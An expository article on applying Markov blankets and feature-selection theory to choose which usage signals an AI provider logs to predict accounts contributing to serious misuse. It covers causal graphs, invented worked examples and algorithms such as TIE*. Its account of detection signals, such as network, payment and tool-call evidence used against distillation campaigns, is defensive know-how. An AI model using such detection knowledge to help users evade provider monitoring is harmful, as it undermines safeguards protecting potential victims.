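# Markov Blankets and the Choice of Usage Signals for Predicting Serious AI Misuse

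## What a provider can see and what a Markov blanket is

The company that runs an AI model, its provider, can record a great deal about how people use it, including what they type, what the model answers, when and from where they connect, and how they pay. A signal is any such variable, whether it describes an account, a conversation or a single action. A large provider could compute hundreds of signals per account. Very few accounts contribute to serious misuse, such as a break-in at a hospital or an attempt to make a weapon, and the provider wants to find them, ideally before anyone gets hurt. Logging every signal is expensive because each one takes storage and computing time. Many signals also reduce the privacy of every user, and nearly all users have done nothing wrong.

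In probability theory, a Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make all remaining variables useless for predicting it. If a provider could find the smallest such set for the variable "this account contributes to serious misuse", it would know which signals to log and could drop the rest without making its predictions worse. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have long used Markov blankets to choose predictors. Nobody appears to have published an application to a provider's usage logs, so the case for or against using them there has to rest on general proofs, results from other kinds of data, and what providers disclose about misuse.

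### The signals

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew up a short inventory. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name six possible inputs to a misuse detector:

1. the user's prompt;
2. the model's first response, which the provider may hold back from the user;
3. the earlier part of the same exchange;
4. the user's past exchanges with AI models;
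5. other users' past exchanges;
6. background information about the user.

The prompt, the response and the running conversation pass through the provider's machines anyway. For histories and background information, the provider has to keep records for weeks or months, or ask people who they are. Shah and colleagues expect a provider to use only some of the six inputs. Some detection techniques cannot take certain inputs, and privacy, the friction of identity checks and expense are reasons to avoid others. If the detector is a language model, each extra page of history requires more computation and delays the answer, while for a human reviewer, extra detail mostly makes the privacy problem worse. For account behaviour, they borrow common warning signs from banking, such as a connection from a sanctioned country, a jump in activity beyond what the customer's profile would suggest, and a change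 in who owns the account.

Before today's chatbots, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, listed the audit information available to businesses that rent out ready-made models for tasks such as face recognition. Their table follows a request through the provider's systems. It starts with metadata (start time, network address, size of the input, resources used), followed by the content of the request and the response, by-products of the processing, such as the numerical encoding of a face, and data the provider derives from all of these, such as a profile of typical use. They used this information to build indicators of misuse. A high rate of face-detection requests might point to surveillance of a whole population, and repeated searches for one face across many unrelated images might point to somebody tracking a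 person. They added that such patterns usually only suggest misuse. They also noted that providers bill by usage and so already collect part of the metadata, which matters for the cost of monitoring.

Neither inventory ranks its items, and a provider on a budget needs a ranking. Intuition is a poor substitute, because the useful signals can have little to do with the text of any one prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, the company's model, and train their own models on them. Individual prompts could look harmless. Anthropic tied the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and traces of shared infrastructure, and in some cases partner companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms. In one of the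 campaigns, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Much of this evidence comes only from comparing accounts, so a provider that logged each account in isolation would not have had it.

The rarity of serious misuse makes choosing signals even harder. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 100,000 contributes to serious misuse, and that a signal fires for every such account but also for one in a hundred innocent accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, the signal fires about 1,001 times and is correct once. The base rate is the share of misusing accounts before the provider considers any signal, here one in 100,000. When the base rate is that low, even a signal that fires for every misusing account is nearly useless by itself. The provider needs a combination of signals and would like to know when that combination is complete.

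### The outcome

Let the outcome to predict, Y, be 1 if an account contributes to serious misuse, such as an intrusion, a weapons effort or large-scale fraud, and 0 if it does not. The definition uses "contributes" because operators spread their work across accounts. In the distillation case, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with unrelated customers' requests, so any single account may have handled only a small part of the operation.

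Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately having an AI system do harm against the developer's wishes, and they concentrate on incidents grave enough to do significant harm to humanity. Most intrusions and frauds fall well short of that. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) is a more workable guide to what counts as serious. It sorts operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons, biology and illicit distillation. Distillation fits the definition of Y awkwardly, since any harm comes later and through somebody else's model. Anthropic also warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical, so they help to define Y but should not be treated as a sample of it.

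If Y means "the provider banned this account", a predictor will learn to predict bans, including those unrelated to serious misuse. Anthropic, for example, can suspend an account for breaching any of its policies, including the one on which countries it serves. Bans are plentiful and already on file. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts from July to December 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The small number of reversals does not solve the problem, because a ban can be correct under the rules and have nothing to do with an intrusion or a weapon.

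A provider can try to predict whether an account will contribute to misuse, using only what it can see before the harm, or judge whether an account already has, using everything that has come to light since. The two tasks call for different signals. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, consider two ways to assess whether someone has Alzheimer's disease: a gene variant that helps to cause it, and a raised level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spine, which the disease produces. A doctor can test for the variant decades ahead, but the protein helps only once the disease is under way, so it is no use for a forecast at age thirty. Similarly, a complaint from a victim may be the best evidence a provider ever gets about an account, but it arrives too late to protect that victim. The monitoring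 that Shah and colleagues describe aims to stop an attacker before severe harm occurs, so it depends mostly on prediction.

### Causal graphs and what they imply

Conditional independence makes precise the idea that a signal adds nothing. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a set of variables Z if X carries no further information about Y once Z is known. In symbols, P(y | x, z) = P(y | z). In *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) use the equivalent form P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z), for every value z that can occur. Another way to say this is that Z screens off X from Y.

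With hundreds of signals the number of possible statements of this kind is astronomical, and nobody could list them. A causal graph packs them into a picture. Its arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and it has no loops. An invented example with five signals is enough to show how it works:

- P, payment irregularity: the card does not match the account's owner, say.
- O, live-system activity: the account has the model operate on computers in real use, as opposed to a test machine.
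- N, technique count: how many distinct attack techniques turn up in its requests.
- W, outside watching: whether a security company, or the target's own staff, monitors the systems that the account touches.
- V, outside report: whether somebody outside tells the provider about the account.

The outcome Y sits among them like this:

```
P → O → Y → V ← W
    ↓
    N
```

The arrows describe an account bought with a bad card and used for work on live systems. Such work involves attack techniques and sometimes ends in serious misuse. Misuse sometimes leads to a report, more often when somebody is watching. The graph simplifies real accounts. For example, it omits the user's intent, which no provider can record and which plausibly drives both the payment and the activity.

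Three small patterns make up every graph of this kind. P → O → Y is a chain. Irregular payment (P) is associated with misuse (Y) only through live-system activity (O), so once the provider knows whether an account works on live systems, payment adds no information about misuse. *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data* (2024) explains that when the middle variable in a chain is held constant, any remaining variation in the last variable comes from its own random noise. N ← O → Y is a fork, in which live-system activity is a common cause of technique count (N) and misuse. Accounts with a high technique count misuse the model more often, but this association also disappears once the provider knows O.

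Y → V ← W is a collider, which behaves in the opposite way. Whether somebody watches the target has no bearing on whether the account misuses the model, so W and Y start out independent, but they become dependent when the provider learns V. Similarly, a car's flat battery and empty tank are unrelated, but a driver who knows the car won't start and then sees that the tank is full has good reason to suspect the battery. Learning anything downstream of the collider also makes W and Y dependent. For example, if a report led the provider to open a case file, seeing the file would link W and Y just as the report does. Scutari and Strimmer (2010), in *Introduction to Graphical Modelling*, call the three patterns serial, diverging and converging connections.

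For larger graphs, the rule is d-separation, which considers every path between X and Y regardless of which way the arrows point. The set Z blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. If Z blocks every path, then Z screens off X from Y in every probability distribution that fits the graph. Adding a variable to Z can undo a separation. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, variable 1 causes both 2 and 3, which jointly cause 4, and 4 causes 5. Knowing 1 separates 2 from 3, but also knowing 5 undoes the separation because 5 is downstream of the collider 4.

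### Blanket, boundary and faithfulness

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the terms "Markov blanket" and "Markov boundary" in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Liu and Liu restate his definitions in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (2018). A set of variables M is a Markov blanket of Y if, once M is known, the remaining variables provide no further information about Y. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket with no proper subset that is also a blanket, so removing any variable from it loses information about Y.

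The distinction between a blanket and a boundary matters here because the set of everything a provider records is trivially a Markov blanket of the outcome, with no other recorded variables left over. A provider therefore saves money by using the boundary, not just any blanket. Many papers write "blanket" when they mean "boundary". *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) states that "boundary" would be more accurate but uses "blanket" anyway. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) adopts the same usage as an explicit convention.

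Given a causal graph, we can find a blanket without any data. Pearl and colleagues derive from d-separation that three groups of variables together always suffice: the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y, and the other direct causes of those effects, or co-parents. The direct causes block every path that enters Y through a cause. The direct effects block the chains that lead from Y to its indirect effects. But each direct effect is also a collider, so knowing its value opens a path from Y to its other causes and whatever lies behind them. The set must include the co-parents to block that path. In the five-signal example, the direct cause is O, the direct effect is V and the co-parent is W, so the blanket is {O, V, W} and excludes P and N.

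Pearl and colleagues add that a blanket read off a graph in this way need not be minimal unless we assume faithfulness. A causal graph guarantees certain independences, but the data might contain others by coincidence. Faithfulness rules these out. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) defines a distribution as faithful to a graph if every conditional independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. Under faithfulness, Liu and Liu note, the direct causes, direct effects and co-parents form the only Markov boundary.

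A failure of faithfulness is easy to construct. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) contains a case with two signals and a numerical outcome. Let Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + X₁ + ε′, where ε and ε′ are independent normal errors with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ is a direct cause of Y, so it is in Y's Markov blanket in the graph. The two signals give two equally noisy readings of Y, X₁ itself and the difference X₂ − X₁. The best estimate of Y is their average, (X₁ + X₂ − X₁)/2 = X₂/2. X₁ cancels out, so it adds nothing to the estimate once X₂ is known, even though it is a direct cause of Y. This cancellation depends on the exact coefficient of X₁ in the second equation. If the coefficient were 1.1 instead of 1, the best estimate would be (X₂ − 0.1 X₁)/2, and X₁ would again improve the estimate slightly.

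A provider that could find the smaller set might benefit more from needing fewer variables than from better accuracy. Piccininni and colleagues list the usual reasons to want few predictors, including cheaper data collection and storage, easier use in new settings, and estimates that people can interpret. They also simulated 100,000 datasets from random causal graphs, each with 25 variables and 10,000 observations, and compared a standard regression on the true boundary with the same regression on all 24 candidate predictors. The boundary had four members on average. The average error in the predicted risks was 0.0188 with the boundary and 0.0197 with all the predictors, and the full set did better in 43 percent of the datasets. The boundary therefore gave slightly better average accuracy with about a sixth of the variables. However, Piccininni and colleagues took the boundary directly from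 the graphs that generated the data, and they used only linear relationships and no hidden variables. They say that real settings are unlikely to be this favorable.

### The five-signal example in numbers

These figures, like the graph, are invented. Among accounts with live-system activity, one in five contributes to serious misuse, so P(Y = 1 | O = 1) = 0.2. Out of 10,000 such accounts, 2,000 contribute to serious misuse and 8,000 do not. The chance of an outside report depends on whether there was misuse and whether somebody was watching.

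| Accounts with O = 1 | Somebody watches (W = 1) | Nobody watches (W = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report if Y = 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a report if Y = 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Reports on 2,000 misusing accounts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reports on 8,000 other accounts | 400 | 8 |
| Probability of misuse, given a report | 0.714 | 0.926 |
| Probability of misuse, given no report | 0.116 | 0.192 |

The probabilities in the last two rows follow from the counts. Real misuse accounts for 1,000 of 1,400 reports (0.714) when somebody is watching and 100 of 108 (0.926) when nobody is. Watchers catch far more misuse but also raise more false alarms, so a report is stronger evidence when nobody is watching. If there is no report, the probability of misuse falls from 0.2 to 0.116 when somebody was watching, but only to 0.192 when nobody was.

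So W matters a good deal, but W alone carries no information about Y. In both columns 2,000 of the 10,000 accounts misuse the model, so a provider that knew only whether somebody was watching would still put the probability at 0.2. An analyst who ranked the five signals by their correlation with misuse would discard W first and keep P and N, whereas the boundary includes W and leaves out P and N. Suppose that outsiders watch half of these accounts. A provider that ignored W would then pool the two columns and assign every reported account a probability of 1,100/1,508, or 0.73, which is about right for the watched accounts and much too low for the unwatched ones.

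The provider can safely drop P and N only if it knows O. In practice, its record of O would probably be the output of a classifier that reads transcripts and makes mistakes. P and N would then become informative again, since each helps in guessing the true value of O. Shah and colleagues recommend combining several detection techniques because they tend to fail in different ways. The same reasoning applies to signals, because a minimal set has no redundant signals to compensate for errors in the others.

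The boundary also depends on when the provider makes its estimate. {O, V, W} is the right set for recognising misuse after outsiders have had time to report it. When an account first starts to work on live systems, no report can exist yet. Without V there is no collider to open, so W has no connection to the outcome, and the boundary among the four available signals, P, O, N and W, is just {O}. The provider's best estimate is 0.2, and nothing else in its logs can improve it. Entering V = 0 at that stage, as a database that fills blanks with zeros might do, would be an error because nobody has had a chance to report anything. It would cut the estimate for a watched account from 0.2 to 0.116. W doesn't help with the early estimate, but a provider that can find it out has a reason to record it early, because nobody can interpret a later report correctly without it.

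## Theory: why the boundary is enough for prediction, and when there is only one

### Why a blanket is enough

A provider that knows a Markov blanket can ignore every other signal, and the proof takes two steps. Divide the recorded signals into a blanket M and the rest, R. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(y | m, r) = P(y, r | m) / P(r | m).

Because M screens off R from Y, the numerator equals P(y | m) P(r | m). The factor P(r | m) cancels, which leaves

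P(y | m, r) = P(y | m).

The left side is the probability of misuse given every signal, and the right side is the probability given the blanket alone. The two are equal for every combination of values that can occur. In the five-signal example, an unwatched account with live-system activity and an outside report has a 0.926 probability of misuse. The probability is still 0.926 after we learn that the card was bad and that the requests covered a dozen attack techniques.

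An ideal predictor, meaning one that knows the true probabilities, therefore does as well with M alone as with all the signals. This holds whatever the provider does with the prediction, as long as the harm from suspending an account, or from leaving it alone, depends only on whether the account is misusing the model. The signals then affect the decision only through the probability of misuse, so the best decision is the same because M gives the same probability as the full set.

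The complete set of signals is also a blanket, so with unlimited data it predicts as accurately as the boundary. With limited data, a learner must estimate a weight for each signal, and every estimate adds some error. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for ordinary linear regression on normally distributed data, using all F signals instead of the k in the boundary raises the expected squared error by about σ²(F − k)/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome and n is the number of cases. With 500 signals, a boundary of 20 and 10,000 cases, the increase is about 5 percent of σ², but it is negligible with ten million cases.

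This formula is for a numerical outcome. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, the small number of confirmed misuse cases limits what a learner can estimate, even though a large provider has millions of accounts.

### The cost of an incomplete set

A provider will rarely have a perfect blanket, so it needs to know how much worse its predictions are with an imperfect set of signals. Log loss is a convenient measure of this. For each account, it is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the predictor gives a 0.926 probability of misuse, the loss is 0.11 bits if the account does misuse the model and 3.75 bits if it does not, so log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

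Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, split the expected log loss into three parts:

expected log loss = model error + I(Y; omitted signals | M) + H(Y | all signals).

The model error arises when the learned probabilities differ from the true probabilities given M. The last term, an entropy, is the uncertainty about Y that remains even with every signal. Only the middle term depends solely on which signals the provider keeps. It is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the omitted signals, given M, and it equals the average over accounts of log₂ [P(y | all signals) / P(y | M)]. If M is a blanket, the two probabilities are always equal and the term is zero. Otherwise, the term is exactly how much omitting those signals increases an ideal predictor's log loss.

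To illustrate, suppose again that outsiders watch half of the 20,000 accounts with live-system activity in the five-signal example, leaving 10,000 unwatched.

| Known besides O = 1 | Expected log loss, bits per account |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7219 |
| Only whether somebody watches (W) | 0.7219 |
| Only whether there is a report (V) | 0.6429 |
| Both V and W | 0.6345 |

A provider that omits W loses 0.6429 − 0.6345 = 0.0084 bits per account. Part of this loss comes from the 108 reported accounts that nobody watches. Without W, the provider gives each of them a 0.73 probability of misuse instead of 0.926. The log loss is then 0.46 bits instead of 0.11 for each of the 100 accounts that misuse the model, and 1.89 bits instead of 3.75 for each of the 8 innocent ones, a net increase of about 19 bits. Over all 20,000 accounts, such differences add up to 167 bits, or 0.0084 per account.

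A provider cannot work out how much information it would lose by dropping several signals by adding up the losses from dropping each one alone. Dropping V loses 0.0874 bits, and dropping both V and W loses the same amount, because W adds no predictive information without V.

Even with the whole boundary, 0.6345 of the original 0.7219 bits of uncertainty remain. A boundary contains all the information about misuse in the recorded signals, but if the logs are poor, that may be too little to predict misuse well.

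The rarity of misuse also makes the absolute figures misleading. If one account in 100,000 contributes to serious misuse, the total uncertainty about Y is only about 0.00018 bits per account, so dropping every signal could not lose more than that. A loss of 0.0001 bits would be more than half of that total. It makes more sense to compare a loss with the information that the full set of signals provides. In the example, omitting W loses about a tenth of that information.

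### Relevance, learners and performance measures

In machine learning, choosing predictors is called feature selection. Koller and Sahami (1996), in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*, argued for treating it as a search for a Markov blanket. They chose to minimise the middle term of the formula above because it seemed a sensible goal. Brown and colleagues later showed that this goal follows from the standard aim of making the observed outcomes as probable as possible.

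Another line of work started from the relevance of individual signals. Kohavi and John, in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, explored how relevance relates to the best set of predictors. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, restate the definitions that John, Kohavi and a third colleague, Pfleger, had proposed:

- A signal is strongly relevant if it still provides information about Y when all the other signals are known.
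- It is weakly relevant if it provides none in that case but does provide some given a smaller set of signals.
- It is irrelevant if it provides none given any set.

In the five-signal example, O, V and W are strongly relevant, while P and N are weakly relevant. W does not predict misuse by itself, but it is strongly relevant because it adds information about misuse to the other four signals. The strongly relevant signals here are exactly the boundary. Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, established this connection between relevance and the Markov blanket for distributions that are faithful to a causal graph.

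A filter method chooses signals from the data before anyone picks a learner, whereas the wrapper method of Kohavi and John tests sets of signals on the learner that will use them. Tsamardinos and Aliferis showed that neither approach is inherently better, and warned that any practical method has to consider the learner and the measure of performance.

The five-signal example shows that the usefulness of a boundary signal can depend on the learner. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, assesses the evidence from each signal separately and multiplies the results. Since W alone is equally common among misusing and innocent accounts, naive Bayes gives it no weight, even though W belongs to the boundary.

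In experiments, the benefit of knowing the boundary also varied with the learner. Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 signals and 1,000 cases. They trained six learners on all the signals, then on only those in the true boundary. Using only the boundary reduced the typical error of ridge regression, which keeps every signal, by a median of 35 percent. The reduction was 12 percent for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, 4 percent for XGBoost, which selects signals as it builds decision trees, and 2 percent for LASSO, a regression that sets many weights to zero. In practice, a provider wouldn't know the true boundary and would have to find it with a search algorithm, which makes mistakes.

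When Wan and colleagues deliberately altered the true boundary, removing one of its members hurt predictions more than adding an unnecessary signal, for every learner and table size they reported. In their linear model, the error caused by an extra signal shrinks as data accumulate, but the error caused by a missing one remains. If accuracy were all that mattered, a provider unsure about a signal should usually keep it.

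Whether prediction needs W can also depend on the performance measure. Suppose a provider sends an account with live-system activity for human review whenever its probability of misuse exceeds 0.5. With or without W, reported accounts exceed this threshold and unreported ones do not, so W affects no decision. If the provider instead suspends accounts automatically above 0.8, it needs W. Without W, every reported account gets a probability of 0.73 and the provider suspends none. With W, the reported accounts that nobody watches get 0.926, so the provider suspends them.

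### When there is only one boundary

A provider that has found a boundary can conclude that it must log exactly those signals only if the boundary is unique. The usual guarantee of uniqueness is the intersection property. Let A, B and Z be sets of signals that do not overlap. Suppose A adds no information about Y once B and Z are known, and B adds none once A and Z are known. The intersection property holds if it always follows that A and B together add none once Z is known.

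*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) sketches why this gives a single boundary. Suppose Y had two boundaries, M₁ and M₂. Let Z be the signals they share, A those only in M₁, and B those only in M₂. Since M₁ is a blanket, B adds nothing to A and Z. Since M₂ is a blanket, A adds nothing to B and Z. By the intersection property, A and B together add nothing to Z. The signals outside both boundaries add nothing to Z, A and B together, so they add nothing to Z either. So Z is a blanket. But a boundary cannot contain a smaller blanket, so A and B are empty, and M₁ and M₂ are the same set.

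*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) points out that some discrete distributions violate the intersection property. An exact copy of an informative signal is enough to cause a violation. If A and B are such copies, neither adds anything once the other is known, but together they add a great deal when Z is empty.

*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) states that there is only one Markov boundary if every combination of values has a positive probability. For continuous signals, *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) gives a continuous joint density as the standard condition. Neither condition is safe to assume for usage logs, because many combinations are impossible. For example, an account that opened yesterday cannot have a month of history, and a classifier's score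 is determined by its input text. Lemeire, Meganck and colleagues (2011) explain that such deterministic relations let two sets of variables contain the same information about a third.

Impossible combinations do not always produce several boundaries, but Y cannot have several boundaries without them. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, prove this for any signal that belongs to some boundaries of Y and not to others. They also show that Y has a single boundary if and only if the strongly relevant signals form a blanket by themselves.

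### Interchangeable signals

Two signals can be interchangeable for prediction without being copies. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, show this with four variables from genetics: a trait T and three genes, A, B and C. A influences both T and B, and T influences C:

```
B ← A → T → C
```

A, B and T can each be 0, 1 or 2. Both {A, C} and {B, C} are boundaries of T, even though the graph shows only {A, C} and neither A nor B determines the other.

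For example, suppose T depends only on whether A equals 2. B equals 2 whenever A does, and otherwise a coin toss decides whether B is 0 or 1. Knowing that A is 0 doesn't reveal whether B is 0 or 1, so the two genes are not copies. But each reveals whether A equals 2, which is all that matters for T, so they predict T equally well no matter how much data is collected. A researcher who reported only {B, C} would predict T well but miss the gene that causes it.

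Usage data could contain similar ties. So far the five-signal example has treated live-system activity, O, as a recorded fact. Suppose instead that the provider has two indirect records of it. One is a tool-call record, which lists the commands that the model issued and the machines they reached. The other is a classifier that reads the text of users' messages. If each reveals O without error, the outcome has two boundaries:

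- the tool-call record, V and W;
- the message-text classifier, V and W.

Both give the same predictions, so the provider can choose the less intrusive one. That is probably the tool-call record, since using it doesn't require a machine to read everything a user types, though commands can contain private material too.

Under the older definitions of relevance, each record here is only weakly relevant because the other can replace it. A provider that kept only strongly relevant signals would discard both and lose O altogether. To avoid this, Borboudakis and Tsamardinos call a signal indispensable if it belongs to every solution, replaceable if it belongs to some but not all, and redundant if it is informative in some context but belongs to none. Here V and W are indispensable, the two records of O are replaceable, and P and N are redundant.

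Two signals can be equally accurate without being interchangeable. Suppose each signal misses one in ten accounts with live-system activity. If they miss the same accounts and otherwise agree, either can replace the other. If their misses are independent, both signals miss only one such account in a hundred, so the provider gains from keeping both. A test for interchangeability therefore has to check whether either signal adds information that the other lacks.

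Exact ties are also fragile. Wang and Wang prove that if Y has several boundaries, adding a little random noise to every signal outside one of them makes that one unique. A few misread messages would break the tie in favour of the tool-call record, and a few lost log entries would break it in favour of the messages. In practice, a provider should therefore expect near-ties, where switching records loses a little information. The provider can estimate that loss and weigh it against privacy.

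### How TIE* lists the alternatives

An algorithm that returns one boundary gives no hint that others exist. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, present a family of algorithms called TIE* that can find all of them, and state that data with several boundaries are common in practice. TIE* builds on any suitable algorithm for finding a single boundary. It works as follows:

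1. Find one boundary, M, using all the signals.
2. Remove some members of the boundaries found so far from the data, and search again among the remaining signals.
3. Check whether the new set predicts Y as well as M does, and keep it if so.
4. Repeat with other removals until none are left to try.

In the usage example, the first search might return the tool-call record, V and W. TIE* then removes the tool-call record, and the next search returns the message-text classifier, V and W. This set predicts equally well, so TIE* keeps it. If TIE* removes V instead, the search returns only the tool-call record, which predicts worse, so TIE* rejects it. If TIE* removes both records of O, the search returns P, N, V and W. This set also predicts worse, because payment and technique count are only imperfect signs of live-system activity.

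Statnikov and Aliferis tested TIE* on artificial data with 72 true boundaries. TIE* found all 72, whether the data had 30 variables or 1,000. Another method, which deletes every variable it has already used, found only one because all the boundaries shared a variable.

They also tested it on simulated data that closely resembled real gene measurements. As the sample grew, the number of equally predictive sets fell at first, because small samples make unequal sets look equal. But from 4,500 cases upwards, it stopped falling and stayed between 160 and 644. Many of these sets contained unnecessary variables, but 53 to 279 remained after excluding any set that contained another. The ties therefore came from both the relationships among the genes and a shortage of data.

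The most demanding test used six pairs of real datasets on human cancer. In each pair, the data for checking the predictions came from a different laboratory or measuring technology. TIE* matched the best average accuracy of any method in five of the six pairs, while each of its competitors did so in at most two. Gene data are very different from usage logs, and the number of interchangeable signals in a provider's records is unknown. But providers compute many signals from the same text, which is a reason to expect some to be interchangeable.

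A complete list of boundaries can be very long. If each of ten signals in a boundary has one exact copy, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boundaries. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos developed an alternative to TIE* that found similar sets and was often orders of magnitude faster.

In the five-signal example, omitting W loses only 0.0084 bits per account with live-system activity. A provider with few confirmed cases of misuse could easily miss this difference in step 3 and accept a set without W as equally good.

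### Why the smallest set may not be the cheapest

Boundaries of the same outcome can differ in size, because one signal may carry the same information as several others combined. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) gives an example with four boundaries. Each contains F, either A or C, and either B or the pair D and E. If B is the full text of every conversation, and D and E are counts that the provider already keeps for billing, the boundaries with four signals are cheaper and more private than those with three.

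The number of signals also depends on how the provider divides up its records. If it treats everything it knows about an account as a single variable called "complete file", that variable alone is a boundary. This is the smallest useful set possible, even though it is also the most intrusive.

The provider therefore has to consider costs explicitly. Teisseyre and Klonecki, in *Controlling costs in feature selection*, observe that most selection methods assume equal costs for all predictors, which may be wrong in medicine, where some tests are expensive. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos suggest choosing the cheapest of the equivalent sets. A provider willing to accept slightly worse predictions can go further and choose M to

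minimise cost(M), subject to I(Y; omitted signals | M) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest loss of information it will tolerate. In the five-signal example, finding out who watches a target may mean approaching outside companies and revealing something about a customer. A provider could reasonably decide that a tenth of the available information is not worth that.

The expense and privacy loss from collecting signals depend on the whole set, so adding up separate estimates for each signal can overstate or understate the total. Once a provider stores transcripts, computing another score from them adds almost no expense. But a rough location and a record of connection times may each reveal little, while together they may identify a person.

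The law or a provider's own policy may forbid recording some signals. Cohen and Parmentier (2019), in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, prove that any permitted subset of the variables in a causal graph still contains a unique smallest blanket, if we count only the independences that the graph implies. This blanket may no longer consist of direct causes, direct effects and co-parents. For example, if a provider may not record O in any form, P and N become useful, and the blanket grows from {O, V, W} to {P, N, V, W}. Forbidding one revealing signal can therefore lead a provider to log more signals about each account and still predict less well.

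## Theory: hidden intent and selectively recorded cases

A provider that is not allowed to record live-system activity (O) still knows which variable it is missing. It cannot log some other variables at all, such as a user's intent, and it learns the outcome Y only for the few accounts that somebody investigates. Both gaps change which signals belong to the boundary, and the missing outcomes can also make a useless signal look useful.

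### When part of the boundary is missing

An invented example shows how much payment irregularity (P) and technique count (N) help a provider that cannot see O. Suppose that one in 100 accounts with irregular payment works on live systems, compared with one in 1,000 other accounts. Half of the accounts on live systems have a high technique count, as do 1 percent of the rest. One in five accounts on live systems is still involved in serious misuse, and no other accounts are. Before any report can arrive, an account with a high technique count has a 6.7 percent probability of serious misuse if its payment is irregular, and about 1 percent if it is not. If the provider could see O, the probability would be 20 percent for accounts on live systems and zero for the rest.

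Erasing O from the causal graph would leave no connection between N and Y, which is wrong, since both depend on O. The standard remedy is latent projection, which Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, uses on the way to the stable blanket, a predictor set that keeps working when conditions change. Latent projection draws an arrow between two recorded variables if a chain of arrows connects them directly or through hidden variables alone. It draws a bidirected edge, ↔, between two recorded variables that share a hidden common cause. Without O, the five-signal example becomes:

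```
P → Y → V ← W
P → N
N ↔ Y
```

The edge N ↔ Y does not mean that either variable affects the other. It means only that something unrecorded affects both.

A variable's district is the variable itself and every variable reachable from it along bidirected edges. Xiang proves that the boundary of Y in such a graph consists of the rest of Y's district, the districts of Y's direct effects, and the direct causes of everything in those districts. Here N is in Y's district, V is a direct effect, and P and W are direct causes of Y and V, so the boundary is {P, N, V, W}.

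Districts can add signals to the Markov boundary that seem unrelated to misuse. Suppose a jump in an account's traffic has two possible hidden causes: a plan to attack somebody, which also leads to misuse, or a product launch at the customer's company, which also makes more of its employees log in. The number of employees logging in is unrelated to misuse by itself. But once the provider has seen the jump in traffic, a high login count makes the innocent explanation more likely, so the count belongs in the boundary. Xiang's proof repeats this step along the chain of bidirected edges. Each signal on the chain is a collider, so knowing its value opens the path to the next one.

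Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, extend the definition to data that also suffer from selection effects. Their graphs have one more kind of link, a plain line without arrowheads. It can appear between two variables when both influence, directly or indirectly, which cases enter the data. The boundary of Y is then the union of:

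- the direct causes and direct effects of Y, and any variable that a plain line joins to Y;
- the other direct causes of Y's direct effects;
- the district of Y and the districts of its direct effects;
- the direct causes of everything in those districts.

Li and colleagues prove that this set screens off all other recorded signals and that no smaller part of it does. They also show that, under faithfulness, the boundary still consists of exactly the strongly relevant signals. This allows a search with only one test per signal, but each test has to hold all the other signals fixed, and with hundreds of signals very few accounts have the same values for all of them.

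### Hidden intent

People with opposite intentions can make the same request. For example, OpenAI notes in *trusted access for cyber* that somebody who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to repair the software or break into it.

Suppose hidden intent directly affects the outcome Y and every signal, and nothing else connects them. Latent projection then joins each signal to Y, and to every other signal, by a bidirected edge. All the signals are therefore in Y's district, so under faithfulness the exact Markov boundary includes every signal. Each signal is a noisy measurement of intent, and while any doubt about intent remains, another measurement shifts the estimate a little. Finding the exact boundary would therefore not help a provider shorten its logs.

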